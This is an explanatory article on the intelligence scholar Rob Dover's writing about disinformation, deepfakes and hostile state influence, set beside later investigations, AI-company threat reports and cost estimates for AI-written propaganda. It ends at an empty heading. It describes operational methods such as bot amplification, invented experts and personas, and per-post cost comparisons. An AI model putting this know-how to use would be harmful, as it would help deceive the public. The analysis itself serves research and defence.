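# Rob Dover on AI-generated disinformation, deepfakes and hostile state influence

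## Who Rob Dover is and what he has written on disinformation

Rob (Robert) Dover is Professor of Intelligence and National Security at the University of Hull, in northern England, and Dean of its business school. His field is intelligence studies, which examines how governments gather secret and open information, interpret it and act on it. He has two degrees from Nottingham and a doctorate from Bristol, according to the University of Hull's *Professor Robert Dover*, and he worked at Bristol, King's College London and Loughborough before his time as an associate professor at Leicester from 2016 to 2021. He joined Hull in February 2021 as a professor within criminology and head of the School of Criminology, Sociology and Policing. By his own account in the University of Hull's *Professor Rob Dover*, he became interim dean of Hull's business, law and politics faculty in April 2024 and was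 confirmed in the post in August 2025. In his profile for The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers, he lists disinformation, conspiracy theories and hybrid conflicts among his research interests.

States spread falsehoods about their rivals long before the internet. Social media let them reach foreign publics directly, and generative AI, software that produces text, pictures, sound and video on request, has made convincing material easier to produce. Dover approaches the subject from the perspective of intelligence agencies, asking who is behind a campaign, what they want from it and how an analyst could tell. He has written only a handful of articles on the subject, and in them he argues from reported incidents rather than experiments of his own.

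### The basic terms

Disinformation is false or misleading material that someone spreads on purpose. Dover (2024), in *Gaza is now the frontline of a global information war*, gave the example of a post on X, formerly Twitter, that showed a burning McDonald's restaurant in New Zealand. The fire was an accident, but the post presented it as an attack by pro-Palestinian protesters on a company they believed supported Israel. The post drew 300,000 views, and people kept arguing about it after it was debunked. The photograph was real and only the caption was false, so making the post didn't require AI.

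Dover does not distinguish between disinformation and misinformation, which is the broader term and includes honest mistakes. In the Gaza article, he writes of "misinformation contractors" who run campaigns for paying customers, though strictly speaking they sell disinformation.

An influence operation is an organised effort, often by a state or its proxies, to change what a foreign public believes or does. It can use disinformation or true material with a slanted framing. A current case involves John Mark Dougan, a former American sheriff's deputy who fled to Russia and became a regular figure in Kremlin propaganda. In *Johnny on the spot*, an investigation for the news outlet The Insider, Lyndell (2026) used an archive of Dougan's hacked messages to connect him with Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that plants false stories for Western audiences.

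A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. Dover reported that during the war in Gaza, deepfake videos showed prominent figures in the Middle East saying things they had not said. Here too he uses the term broadly, applying it to edited battle footage from Ukraine and altered scenes from military computer games that people passed off as film from Gaza. An old clip with a new label is fake, but it is not a deepfake, and the two have to be counted separately to measure how much AI adds to the problem.

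Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is drawn from material that anyone can lawfully obtain, such as news, social media posts and commercial satellite images. An analyst might, for example, match a video on Telegram with a satellite picture of the same street to establish where a missile landed. The war in Ukraine has made OSINT much more important, according to *Baltic Rim Economies 1/2026* (2026), an overview from the Finnish think tank Centrum Balticum. Relying on OSINT makes disinformation a problem for intelligence agencies as well as the public, because their analysts read the same feeds where adversaries post fakes.

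### First pieces: the pandemic and Ukraine

Dover's earliest relevant work is *Populism, Anti-System Politics and the Media* (2021), a seven-page chapter in a collection on journalism in the age of Covid-19, Trump and Brexit. Abramis published the collection in 2021 and Routledge in 2022, so the chapter appears under both dates. In the abstract, Dover blames anti-system politicians in power, together with compliant media, for the climate of disinformation during the pandemic. He mentions neither foreign states nor AI there.

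A few months later, Dover (2022) focused on foreign states in *Ukraine-Russia*. Writing on 2 February 2022, three weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, he argued that the war's first attacks had already hit computer networks. He centred his argument on hybrid or sub-threshold warfare, in which an attacker harms its target by means that stay below the level at which the victim or its allies would normally respond with arms. Commentators often call this the Gerasimov doctrine, after a 2013 speech by the Russian general Valery Gerasimov. Dover noted that many people had misread the speech, which was really a critique of Nato, but he still used the label because he thought Russia had become expert at the practice.

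Dover's article for The Conversation is mostly about cyberattacks, with disinformation as one weapon among several. He described attacks on Ukraine from the previous month. On 13 January, Microsoft reported malware on Ukrainian computers that looked like ransomware but deleted files instead of locking them until the victim paid. A day later, attackers replaced the front pages of Ukrainian government and media sites for several hours with a message telling readers to be afraid and "wait for the worst". There were also reports of a marked rise in disinformation on Ukrainian social media. Dover wrote that all of this had a single purpose, to wear down public morale so that invasion and occupation would be easier.

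He discussed this alongside older cases. In 2007 Russian hackers used a worldwide network of hijacked computers to flood Estonian banks, media outlets and the parliament with traffic and force them offline. In 2008 a cyberattack, a disinformation campaign and meddling in domestic politics preceded Russia's attack on Georgia. In December 2015 hackers got into the control panel of a Ukrainian power station and cut off heating to 223,000 people for six hours.

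The article also discusses Western countries, and this passage matters most for the study of disinformation. Dover wrote that since 2015, campaigns by Russia's proxies, or ones that others attributed to them, had touched several European elections, the Brexit referendum and the pandemic, and had produced "notable levels of public confusion and societal fractures". Yet none had warranted an armed response, and governments had sometimes declined to investigate for diplomatic reasons. This account explains well why a state would choose such methods, but it is weaker on their effects. Dover gave no figures for the confusion or the fractures, both of which are far harder to count than people without heating. The article does not mention AI.

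### *Hacker, Influencer, Faker, Spy*

Hurst published Dover's main book on the digital age, *Hacker, Influencer, Faker, Spy*, in October 2022. E-International Relations' *Author profile*, written while he was still at Leicester, gave its expected publication date as winter 2020. According to Hurst, the book argues that intelligence agencies reflect the societies they serve, so a society that lives online will have spies who are fixated on the internet and share its troubles over privacy, national borders and disinformation.

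Dover describes intelligence agencies as working amid plausible deniability, uncertainty and distrust of authority. Plausible deniability means that a government can arrange a hostile act so that it can credibly deny involvement, which online anonymity makes easier. An agency answers to one national public but faces opponents who operate across borders. That public wants protection and also fears spies with near-godlike powers, an image drawn largely from news and popular culture. He proposes rebuilding intelligence around open sources and shrinking the secret state.

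The book has two parts, which Perlego's *Hacker, Influencer, Faker, Spy* (2022) lists as "Enforcing Liberal Hegemony" and "The Public Consumption of Intelligence". The titles suggest a work more about power and public belief than technology, and Dover's own description supports this reading. In *Robert Dover's "Hacker, Influencer, Faker, Spy"*, written for a blog that asks writers to open their books at page 99, Dover (2023) called the political role of intelligence a really important concept. He meant that intelligence work helps set and then police the assumptions through which people in Western democracies see politics, society and threats. He traced those assumptions through spy novels, films, television and video games.

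Dover discusses AI at the end, in a forecast that also covers automation, quantum computing and the metaverse. He limited the forecast to five years, until late 2027, because teachers of intelligence analysis generally expect forecasts to have some validity over that period. It predates by about a month the release of ChatGPT, which brought large language models (AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text to produce and analyse language) to a mass public.

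Disinformation is one of the pressures on the agencies in this book, not its subject. The passages that reviewers cite by page deal mostly with the conditions in which it grows. On page 49 Dover discusses how the Iraq wars and other events soured the public on experts and widened the gap between rulers and ruled. On page 183 he writes that official information has not opened up as promised, while governments have become better able to monitor and counter people who investigate them. On page 269 he warns that citizens accept surveillance tools for use against enemies, but a state can also use them on political movements that are less obviously hostile. We can reasonably infer from these separate pages that Dover regards a government's lost credibility as an opening for foreign propaganda, though he may not put it that way himself.

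Those page references come from the fullest published criticism of the book, a June 2023 review in *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's journal. The reviewer, a serving officer who writes as Graham Alexander, thought the book worth reading but very hard to read. He called the prose "vintage ivory tower", complained that Dover bounced between topics with no obvious connection, and wished for a better editor. He also caught mistakes. Dover names Richard Grenell as President Trump's final director of national intelligence, but that was John Ratcliffe. Dover also calls Kim Philby a double agent, though Philby was a Soviet spy throughout his career in British intelligence. Alexander also doubted a claim that most Hollywood studios had presented the "war on terror" as a clash of civilisations and so helped the Bush administration press for antiterror laws.

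These objections are not equally strong. The Grenell slip is a plain error. The Philby complaint is about a term that many writers use loosely. Alexander's remark that "Global North" has no clear meaning will puzzle scholars of international relations, who routinely use it for the richer countries. None of these objections affects what Dover says about disinformation, but they are a reason to check his incidental facts before relying on them.

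Alexander reserved his praise for the larger argument. He thought that Dover's distance from intelligence work freed him from tactical concerns and let him see social and technological trends, and he found the pages on Iraq and the loss of trust "uncomfortably credible". His praise is more notable because he is a CIA officer and the book calls for a smaller secret state. He was less taken with the ending, in which Dover concedes that there is a better way for intelligence but "no obvious pathway to it", and called it possibly anodyne but also appropriate.

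The analyst Beth Whittaker's 2024 review in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* was warmer. Hurst reprints a line from the journal recommending the book as "an excellent reference point" on digitisation and intelligence. It also quotes *CHOICE*, a review magazine for academic librarians, which called the book an "ambitious, sweeping, post-structuralist analysis". Post-structuralists hold that categories such as "threat" are partly created by language and power, which fits Dover's interest in who gets to frame a danger. Publishers choose quotations to sell books, and the most glowing one here comes from a colleague, Michael Goodman of King's College London, who edited another volume with Dover that same year. He predicted that the book would become a classic.

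### Writings since 2024

Dover first wrote at any length about AI-made fakes in the Gaza article of 12 February 2024, which traces online propaganda from its makers to its audience. Only three of the article's seventeen paragraphs are about AI, two on faked photographs and videos and one on automated accounts.

Dover returned to the subject of Russia that December in *Russia is already at war with the west*. He argued that Moscow had seen itself as in conflict with the West since it occupied Crimea in 2014, and he set out the Russian scale of conflict, which climbs from "armed conflict" through local and regional wars to large-scale war between coalitions. He mentioned influence operations briefly and again did not mention AI. Russian political interference, he wrote, had damaged European politics and, along with the rise of far-right populist groups, had made a collective European response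 harder. He also wanted the public to understand Russian aims well enough to tell which politicians were in effect serving them. In a November 2025 post, Dover (2025) linked to his new Conversation article on the first indictments connected with Donald Trump's "grand conspiracy" theory, and described the article as some brief thoughts on the use of law as politics.

Dover's only piece wholly about AI is *The impact of large language models on intelligence*, a single page (p. 67) in the 22 January 2026 issue of Centrum Balticum's *Baltic Rim Economies*. He signed it as Dean of the Hull University Business School. In it he considers what such models can do for intelligence analysts and how an adversary might manipulate them, but he does not use the words "disinformation" or "deepfake". Other contributors to the issue did write about disinformation, including Sarita Blomqvist, on fake news in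 the age of AI, and Filippa Lentzos and Gemma Bowsher, on disinformation about chemical, biological and nuclear threats. Dover's own writing on fakes deals only a little with AI, so any account of his views on AI-generated disinformation has to combine that writing with this page, which mostly leaves fakes out, and rests partly on the reader's inference.

His latest publication does not fill that gap. In *Human Intelligence*, a post from November 2026, Stanier, Nunan and Dover (2026) introduced their 468-page handbook for practitioners of human intelligence (HUMINT), which is intelligence that agencies obtain from people such as informants and undercover officers. They argued that technology can show a great deal about what people are doing but may be worse at explaining why they do it or what they intend next. They expect AI to bring HUMINT opportunities and new vulnerabilities, but do not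 name the vulnerabilities. Ian Stanier seems to have drafted the post, since one sentence refers to "Robert Dover, Jordan Nunan and I", so its remarks on AI are more safely treated as a position Dover shares than as his own wording.

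## How Dover says propaganda is made and spread, and what AI adds

In the Gaza article, Dover describes how people make misleading material, test it, spread it on social media and benefit from the time governments and journalists need to respond. AI matters only in the making and the spreading. Since he published the article in February 2024, researchers and AI companies have described enough real operations to check much of his account.

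### Making the material

The simplest method Dover describes is slanted framing, which needs no falsehood. A propagandist presents real events and violent pictures, often with hate speech added, so that one side looks guilty and the other vindicated. Much of the rest is what people usually call fake news, though its makers often start from something real. They caption an old photograph as new, or pass off old TikTok videos and computer game clips as footage of the current fighting. Dover also mentions fake social media accounts in the names of government agencies.

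Dover reports that digital forensics experts found AI-made photographs of bloodied babies and abandoned children in Gaza circulating widely in November 2023, when journalists were trying to establish whether Hamas had beheaded babies in its attack on Israel on 7 October. Dover only notes the coincidence, but the harm is easy to see, since reporters had to rule out invented pictures of suffering children while they looked for evidence about real ones. The deepfakes of Middle Eastern public figures are a similar use of AI. In both cases, the propagandist no longer has to find a suitable picture. Fact-checkers can often expose a recycled photograph by tracing it to its first publication, but an AI-made one has no earlier original.

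Dover's most detailed example, the false caption on a photograph of a burning McDonald's, needed none of this. A forensic examination of the photograph would have found nothing wrong, because the lie was about the cause of the fire, which the photograph did not show. AI could have written the caption, but a person could also have done so in a few seconds. Dover does not say who wrote the post or whether bots promoted it, so the example shows how people make a fake and how slowly a correction works, but not the organised testing and promotion that he describes between those stages.

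### Testing messages and hiring help

According to Dover, contractors sell disinformation campaigns on the dark web, the part of the internet that people reach through anonymising software. Much like marketing firms, they test messages and measure the response. Groups of activists also use dark web forums to agree on wording, pictures, timing and targets. Dover describes no role for AI at this stage, and he doesn't name any contractors or give prices.

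Later evidence confirms that the contractors exist, but many work fairly openly. *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (Hanhijärvi, 2026), a paper for the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats (Hybrid CoE), found that Russia outsources much of its overseas propaganda. One of the busiest contractors is the Social Design Agency, which is behind the Doppelganger operation that copies the look of real news sites. The contractors and the Russian agencies they serve are often rivals, and their efforts overlap or contradict one another.

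OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes two operations in this trade, neither of which fits Dover's picture of anonymous traders on the dark web very well. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, banned accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. One user had asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services Rybar could sell, including social media accounts, paid articles in French-language media and a supposed investigative journalism site about Africa. In the second operation, a for-hire operator in Pakistan worked with Russian speakers to defend Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged cult leader under arrest in Argentina. The instructions required each fake account to post 20 times a day. This operation seems to have served a private client rather than a state.

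There is less evidence that contractors test messages as carefully as marketing firms do. Hanhijärvi cites leaked documents in which Russian operators treat attention from Western media as a measure of success. An operator who counts headlines learns what gets noticed and has results to show a paying customer, but doesn't learn whether anyone changed their mind.

### Spreading it faster than anyone can answer

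Dover says that government agents or their proxies staff troll farms in countries including China, North Korea and Russia, though he gives no example from North Korea. The staff choose messages they think will change attitudes and promote those messages through coordinated campaigns. The troll farms increasingly use "AI-driven bots", which he says are programmed to spread particular narratives, key words or phrases. One bot posts a message and a network of others reposts it. Search engines and social media platforms rank posts partly by popularity, so this false activity can bring the message to real people, whose reactions then spread it further. Provocative posts spread especially well because they draw more reactions.

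Most of this worked before generative AI. A simple program can repost a message without generating any text. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) used data released by Twitter to estimate how much fake activity came from state-linked groups before December 2021. The totals were about 17 million tweets each for Serbia and Saudi Arabia, 5 million for Russia and 3.9 million for China, and they are probably large undercounts. Older networks often pasted the same text into many accounts, which helped investigators connect them, but a language model can word each post differently. Dover's phrase "AI-driven bots" could cover both simple reposting programs and bots that use language models, so it is unclear how much of the spreading he attributes to new technology.

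Hanhijärvi reports that the Russian state broadcaster Russia Today used AI-enhanced software to spread disinformation on a large scale, and that another operation used AI models or ordinary automation to synchronise thousands of posts aimed at Moldova.

The last stage in Dover's account is delay. People share material through encrypted services such as WhatsApp and Telegram, where governments struggle to trace it, and many thousands of people may have seen a fake on several channels before the authorities identify it. Journalists cannot check posts about Gaza as fast as they appear, and the deaths of so many reporters there have made accurate news harder to gather. Dover does not connect AI with this delay, though a faster supply of fakes would presumably leave more posts waiting to be checked.

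The delay varies a lot between services. A Chinese operator whose ChatGPT account OpenAI banned had reported to superiors that platforms took down almost 200 of their accounts in the first few days of one campaign. Platforms can remove accounts that post in public, but they are much less likely to notice a fake that friends share in a private group. Telegram has both private chats and public channels like Rybar's, so encryption explains only some of the difficulty there.

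### Was the Gaza propaganda organised?

Dover considers it "likely" that much of the online propaganda about Gaza did not come from individual supporters posting at random. He bases this on what is known about misinformation on other subjects, and did not trace the accounts.

Investigators have since traced some Gaza material to organised groups. Hanhijärvi lists three Russian operations, Doppelganger, CopyCop and Matryoshka, among the most active users of generative AI for fake news sites. Their misleading articles covered the war between Israel and Hamas as well as the one in Ukraine. Russian-linked accounts also shared manipulated pictures of Gaza. This shows that professionals took part, but not that they produced much of what people saw. Measuring their share would require tracing a broad sample of false posts about Gaza to their sources, because investigators looking for networks will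 find more of them than of angry individuals. Even with a good sample, it would be hard to decide how to count a fake that a troll farm started and thousands of sincere supporters passed on.

### What a post costs

Dover does not discuss cost, a common reason for expecting AI to increase the amount of propaganda. C. Shawn Eib, head of investigations at the detection firm Alethea, said in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* that generative AI had lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to offer propaganda services.

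Musser, then at Georgetown University, estimated the saving. Press reports about Russian troll farms put wages at roughly $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output at 5 to 25 posts an hour. Musser used these figures to estimate that a human-written post cost $0.44 on average. At 2023 prices, a post of about 40 tokens (the word fragments by which AI companies charge) cost at most $0.0024 from a commercial model, less than 1/180 as much.

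Few propagandists in 2023 would have let a model post unchecked, so Musser also considered having a person review its drafts. The cost of each usable post is then the cost of generating and checking one draft, divided by the share of drafts that are usable. Suppose a reviewer works five times as fast as a writer, three quarters of the drafts are usable, and generating a draft costs one cent, which is Musser's average across different ways of running a model. Checking a draft costs $0.088, the total per draft is $0.098, and each usable post costs about $0.13.

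| Who produces the posts | Cost per post | Cost of 10 million posts |
|---|---|---|
| People write every post | $0.44 | $4.4 million |
| A model writes, a person checks | $0.13 | $1.3 million |
| A commercial model writes, nobody checks | up to $0.0024 | up to $24,000 |

The saving of about $3.1 million with a reviewer is close to Musser's estimate, which averages over many possible wages and working speeds. If only a quarter of the drafts were usable, the cost would rise to $0.39 a post and most of the saving would disappear. Today's models write far better than those of 2023, so the higher share of usable drafts is now more realistic and checking matters less.

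Newer figures are consistent with this. *Tailored Truths* (2025), an experiment in which people debated with a language model, put the cost of a fifteen-minute debate at about $0.0045. For comparison, it cites a report by NewsGuard, which rates news sites, that Russian troll farm workers earned the equivalent of $660 a month for 100 comments a day. At 22 working days a month, that is $0.30 a comment, well within Musser's range.

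These sums leave out everything that happens after someone writes the post. Musser excluded the cost of fake accounts and distribution, and warned that maintaining many accounts often costs more than writing the content. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) supports that warning. It used paid advertisements to bring people into conversation with a chatbot. In one version each conversation cost $3.68, of which about five cents went on running the model. If the conversations worked as well as they had in survey experiments, each vote gained would cost $74, or $48 in the cheapest version. The paper's estimate for conventional campaigning was about $100. AI might therefore make persuasion cheaper, but nearly all the money still goes on getting people to listen. Rybar's plans in Africa fit this pattern, as they included local agents and large public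 events as well as online work. The most ambitious proposal had an annual budget of up to $600,000.

### What later investigations found

In the Rybar case, one user had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The most viewed tweet got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed got 57 on an account with 827. Since the same model wrote all six tweets at the same time, OpenAI concluded that the size of the following probably mattered more than AI authorship. Six tweets are a small sample, but the result supports Dover's emphasis on amplification.

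Hanhijärvi reached a similar conclusion about countries. In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world", and Russia adopted a national AI strategy two years later. Sanctions have since restricted its access to chips, and it lacks skilled people and private investment. Russian operators therefore mostly use publicly available AI tools, many of them Western. China has strong models, and its operators use them to gather data and target individuals as well as to write. In Hanhijärvi's judgement, lagging behind China technically has not made Russia's campaigns smaller or less damaging. Russia mainly wants to cause confusion, and crude material is often enough to do that.

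Most of the AI-assisted campaigns Hanhijärvi studied, from both countries, drew little interest from real users. OpenAI found the same with Newstop Africa, an operation whose TikTok channel used an AI newsreader. The most popular of its 56 videos had 63,300 views and the least popular had 87, and the company saw no sign that the videos had spread any further. One exception Hanhijärvi mentions is a network of more than 30 pro-Chinese YouTube accounts that gathered over 120 million views by December 2023, though a view count doesn't show who watched or what they thought of the videos.

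Other recent operations did better using a method Dover left out. He describes propaganda spreading from anonymous accounts to the public through ranking algorithms. Several newer campaigns instead invented an expert or an institution and persuaded editors to publish the material. One Russian operation wrote articles for African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found the name on 53 articles but no credible evidence that Godsin exists. The operation's Facebook pages had few followers, so almost all of its success came from editors publishing the articles.

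In August 2026 OpenAI banned Russian accounts that had been promoting the International Burke Institute. The institute is a self-described "expert community" based in Israel, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). Some researchers said the institute had falsely claimed them as affiliates, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (2026). An Iranian group used seven invented Western journalists and nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

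The furthest-reaching of these operations used AI mainly for office work. A group of Russians ran a front called the Social Research Center in Latin America, largely to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reported that local employees apparently did real research for the centre without knowing who was behind it, and produced much of what it published. The operators used ChatGPT to help forge leaked documents, but Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reported that they mostly used it to write reports to an unknown superior. OpenAI placed the operation in Category 5 on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. It was the first operation at that level that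 OpenAI had disrupted.

OpenAI's evidence is valuable because the company can match what a user asked for with what later appeared online. But the company can see only how its own products are used, and it has a commercial interest in showing that it catches abuse early. Some of its information comes from operators' reports to their bosses, which the operators have a strong incentive to exaggerate. Groups that run a model on their own computers leave no record with any AI company, so the published cases probably overrepresent careless operators.

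### Personal targeting and automated agents

Dover mentions targeting only as something that activists discuss on forums. More recent claims concern campaigns that tailor messages to individuals. In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University described documents leaked from the Chinese company GoLaxy. The documents outline a system that mines social media profiles and creates artificial personas that can adapt what they write to the person they are talking to. GoLaxy allegedly used these personas before Taiwan's 2024 election and against opponents of Hong Kong's national security law. Axios reported that the documents also show profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures.

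GoLaxy denied the claims, and Axios could not verify the documents, which the researchers had not released. Hanhijärvi treats the case as established but relies on newspaper coverage of the same leak, so Hanhijärvi's account does not independently confirm it. A profile of a politician also shows only that someone collected information, not that a persona ever contacted the politician or that the contact worked.

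OpenAI found firmer evidence of personal targeting in the account of a user associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user described 300 operators in a single province, equivalent teams elsewhere, and AI systems for monitoring and profiling targets, translating text and producing content. The effort looks like a poor way to reach the public. The user's unit made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 (under 0.3 per cent) drew more than 300 shares or comments. But some of the work targeted individuals, and a campaign to frighten or exhaust one person can succeed without a large audience. Operators claimed to have spread a false report that the dissident Jie Lijian had died, using a fake obituary and pictures of a gravestone, and such a rumour did circulate in 2023.

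The same user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, shortly before she became prime minister. The model refused, and the campaign apparently went ahead without it. Musser had anticipated this in 2023, calculating that even ideal monitoring by the company with the better model would add less than $250,000 to the cost of ten million posts if the propagandist could switch to a freely available model that worked 90 per cent as well.

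Automated agents would go further than the bots Dover described. An agent can choose its next step, read the replies and adjust, rather than just repeating a message or following a script as a bot does. Hanhijärvi, who finished collecting data in September 2025, listed agents as a future risk that could take over writing for fake accounts and running them. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a step in that direction, with users asking ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms, though people were still directing that work.

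*AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025) showed that small models on ordinary computers could write coherent political messages in the voice of an invented person, with another automated system judging the results. The description of that person affected the output more than the choice of model did. When the models had to answer opposing arguments, their output followed the assigned ideology more closely and included more extreme content. Olejnik also found that the invented people were very consistent, which could help investigators detect them.

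## Effects on public trust, elections and governments

In the Gaza article, Dover argues that online propaganda makes it "harder and harder" for ordinary people and expert professionals to work out what is true. As a result, he says, journalists cannot check claims as fast as they appear, critics on both sides accuse news outlets of bias, and people who find traditional news inadequate or hard to come by are more likely to turn to social media, where much of the false material is. There the propaganda divides people into "them" and "us". By shaping public opinion, it could eventually affect governments and the battlefield.

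Dover supports some of these steps better than others. He illustrates the first two with the faked pictures of injured children and the McDonald's story. He says that people have moved from news to social media but gives no audience figures. On division, he mostly describes how propagandists want people to "take sides, harden their positions", and gives no measure of whether their opinions changed. He presents the effect on governments and battlefields only as a "danger".

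Ten months later, in his article on Russia's conflict with the West, Dover stated something close to that last step as fact when he blamed Russian political interference for damaging European politics. But political interference includes more than disinformation, and he doesn't show how much of the damage came from fakes. In the same article, he also blames decades of low defence spending, poor coordination and dependence on the United States.

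### Politicians and media at home

In his chapter on Covid-19, Dover blamed a similar confusion on anti-system politicians (those hostile to the established political order) and compliant media. His article on Ukraine a few months later also connected the pandemic with campaigns linked to Russia's proxies. Both can be true, since a foreign campaign can exploit confusion that domestic politicians started. In that case, the amount of public confusion does not show how well Russia is doing, and closing every foreign troll farm would not remove the domestic source.

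Evidence from the United States supports the domestic part of this argument. Ciaran Martin, who set up and ran Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, discussed it with the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee for *The future of news* (2024). During the 2020 election, American officials ran a service called Rumor Control, which quickly rebutted claims such as one that polling stations in Georgia were closing early. Martin said a worrying share of these rumours came from Americans and called the country's homegrown disinformation problem "entirely self-sustaining". He did not see domestic activity on that scale in Britain.

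Some disinformation has a commercial motive. After a 17-year-old murdered three girls in Southport, in north-west England, in July 2024, the website Channel3Now published a false name for the suspect. *False information spread following Southport stabbings made by AI for profit* (Regent, 2026) reports that the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, concluded that the site existed to make money. According to CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, Kremlin-linked operators also exploited the aftermath by taking up the claim of "two-tier policing", that police treat some groups more harshly than others. CREST found that Russian operators systematically look for grievances already present in a country and amplify them, which makes it increasingly hard to tell whether a given message has a Russian link.

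### Ciaran Martin's objection

Dover's Gaza article does not mention elections. He came closest to an argument about them in 2022, when he remarked that campaigns linked to Russia's proxies had touched several European votes and the Brexit referendum, but he did not say there that they had changed a result. His published argument is about war and trust, so the evidence on elections has to come from others.

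Martin made the best-known case against alarm in a Guardian article the month before Britain's July 2024 general election, available from the Rawabet Center as *Deepfakes are here and can be dangerous, but ignore the alarmists*. He predicted that deepfakes would not harm British elections, and argued that commentators were mistaking activity and intent for impact. He could find only two democratic elections in the previous decade that digital interference had credibly and seriously affected, America's in 2016 and Slovakia's in 2023.

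Only the Slovak case involved a deepfake. In the American one, Russian hackers stole genuine information from the Democratic campaign and leaked it. Martin told the Lords that the fake Slovak audio recording seemed to have had an effect, but that nobody could know whether it had decided the result. Chance also helped the recording, because Meta, which owns Facebook, had a policy for removing fake videos but none for audio, and Slovak restrictions on election reporting made it unlawful for the media to announce that the recording was fake.

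Martin thinks making a fake now costs almost nothing, but getting people to believe it still takes skill. He gave the example of a 2024 Russian deepfake in which Ukraine's national security adviser appeared on a well-known television programme and admitted involvement in a terrorist attack in Moscow. The production was excellent, but the programme's makers said they had never broadcast it, and Martin thought it fooled nobody outside Russia.

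Martin also argued that unfounded warnings do harm. In June 2016 Britain's voter registration website crashed shortly before the deadline for the Brexit referendum. Investigators established that a television debate had pushed applications to double the expected number. A parliamentary committee nevertheless said a year later that it did not rule out foreign interference. Martin said that raising such an alarm without evidence is "not a neutral act", because voters who hear often enough that their elections are compromised will start to believe it. He measured Russia's success in 2016 by the fact that Americans were still arguing about it eight years later.

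Martin was not answering Dover, but the objection applies to Dover's unquantified claim in 2022 that Russian campaigns had confused and divided the public. Both see public trust as the target, but they disagree about whether talking about the threat protects that trust or erodes it. Dover wants the public to learn more about Russian aims, while Martin wants strong evidence before anyone announces that Russia is achieving them. Despite his confidence, Martin worried about deepfakes in individual local contests, and about patient operations such as the one in 2019 that put stolen but genuine British trade documents into the hands of the Leader of the Opposition during an election campaign.

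### What researchers found in elections from 2024 to 2026

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) tested predictions like Martin's by monitoring elections as they happened. In May 2024 they reported signs of AI interference in 19 of the 112 national elections held since January 2023, according to TechInformed. That summer they followed the British, French and European Parliament campaigns, and confirmed just 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in Britain, according to the IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024). Europarabct reported 11 for the French and European votes combined. The American presidential campaign that autumn produced "far higher" but still moderate volumes, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024).

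CETaS found no conclusive evidence that this material had meaningfully changed any election result in 2024. Stockwell's main reasons, in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, were that there was little AI-made material compared with ordinary false statements by politicians and influencers, and that the people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with them. According to the technology news site DIGIT, the researchers also compared candidates' actual results with their expected ones. That method would expose a dramatic upset, but it could miss a small effect in a close race because forecasts are often wrong by a few points.

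Experiments on political advertising give a further reason to expect small effects. *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a review of AI in the 2024 elections, cites Kalla and Broockman, who pooled 40 US field experiments on campaign contact and advertising and found an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate in general elections. Nine new experiments of their own also averaged zero. In another trial, about 1.7 million persuadable voters were each shown an average of 754 political advertisements over eight months, with only small effects on turnout. *Don't Panic (Yet)* notes that most people reach an election with long-standing loyalties, which a new message rarely overrides. However, these trials tested open advertising, and a recording that seems to catch a candidate in a scandal might work differently.

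Jennings and Chadwick (2024), in *Universities must lend their weight to combating AI disinformation*, warned against concluding that nothing had happened. In the last weekend of the British campaign, Australian journalists exposed a coordinated foreign operation on Facebook that used AI-generated pictures, including some of asylum seekers massing on the coast. The campaign group Global Witness found that automated accounts on X had posted divisive material about climate change and migration that users viewed 150 million times. These operations used few deepfake videos, and Jennings and Chadwick suggested that AI-written text, still images and audio could matter more. Their examples show that the activity was real and larger than a count of viral deepfakes implies, but not whether it persuaded anyone.

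AI-generated disinformation changed in 2025, mostly in volume and variety. In *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots*, Stockwell (2025) described financial scams that used elections as bait, attempts to lower turnout, and attacks that plant false material for chatbots to repeat. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact suspected AI involvement in four of the fact checks it published in November 2024 and in at least 27 in October 2025. It called this evidence anecdotal in *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025), because its staff choose which claims to check.

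Most published figures for 2026 measure exposure. A poll for the think tank Demos, reported in Newswav's *UK faces ‘democratic emergency’ as 16 million see political deepfakes online*, found that 30 per cent of adults, or about 16.5 million people, encountered political deepfakes or other AI-generated content online before Britain's local elections. But 43 per cent of respondents were not confident that they could recognise a deepfake, so some probably missed fakes and others may have counted real footage. In Portugal's presidential election, monitors found 48 significant disinformation cases, a count not limited to AI, according to EU DisinfoLab. Hostility to immigration was the most prominent theme.

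### Doubting what is real

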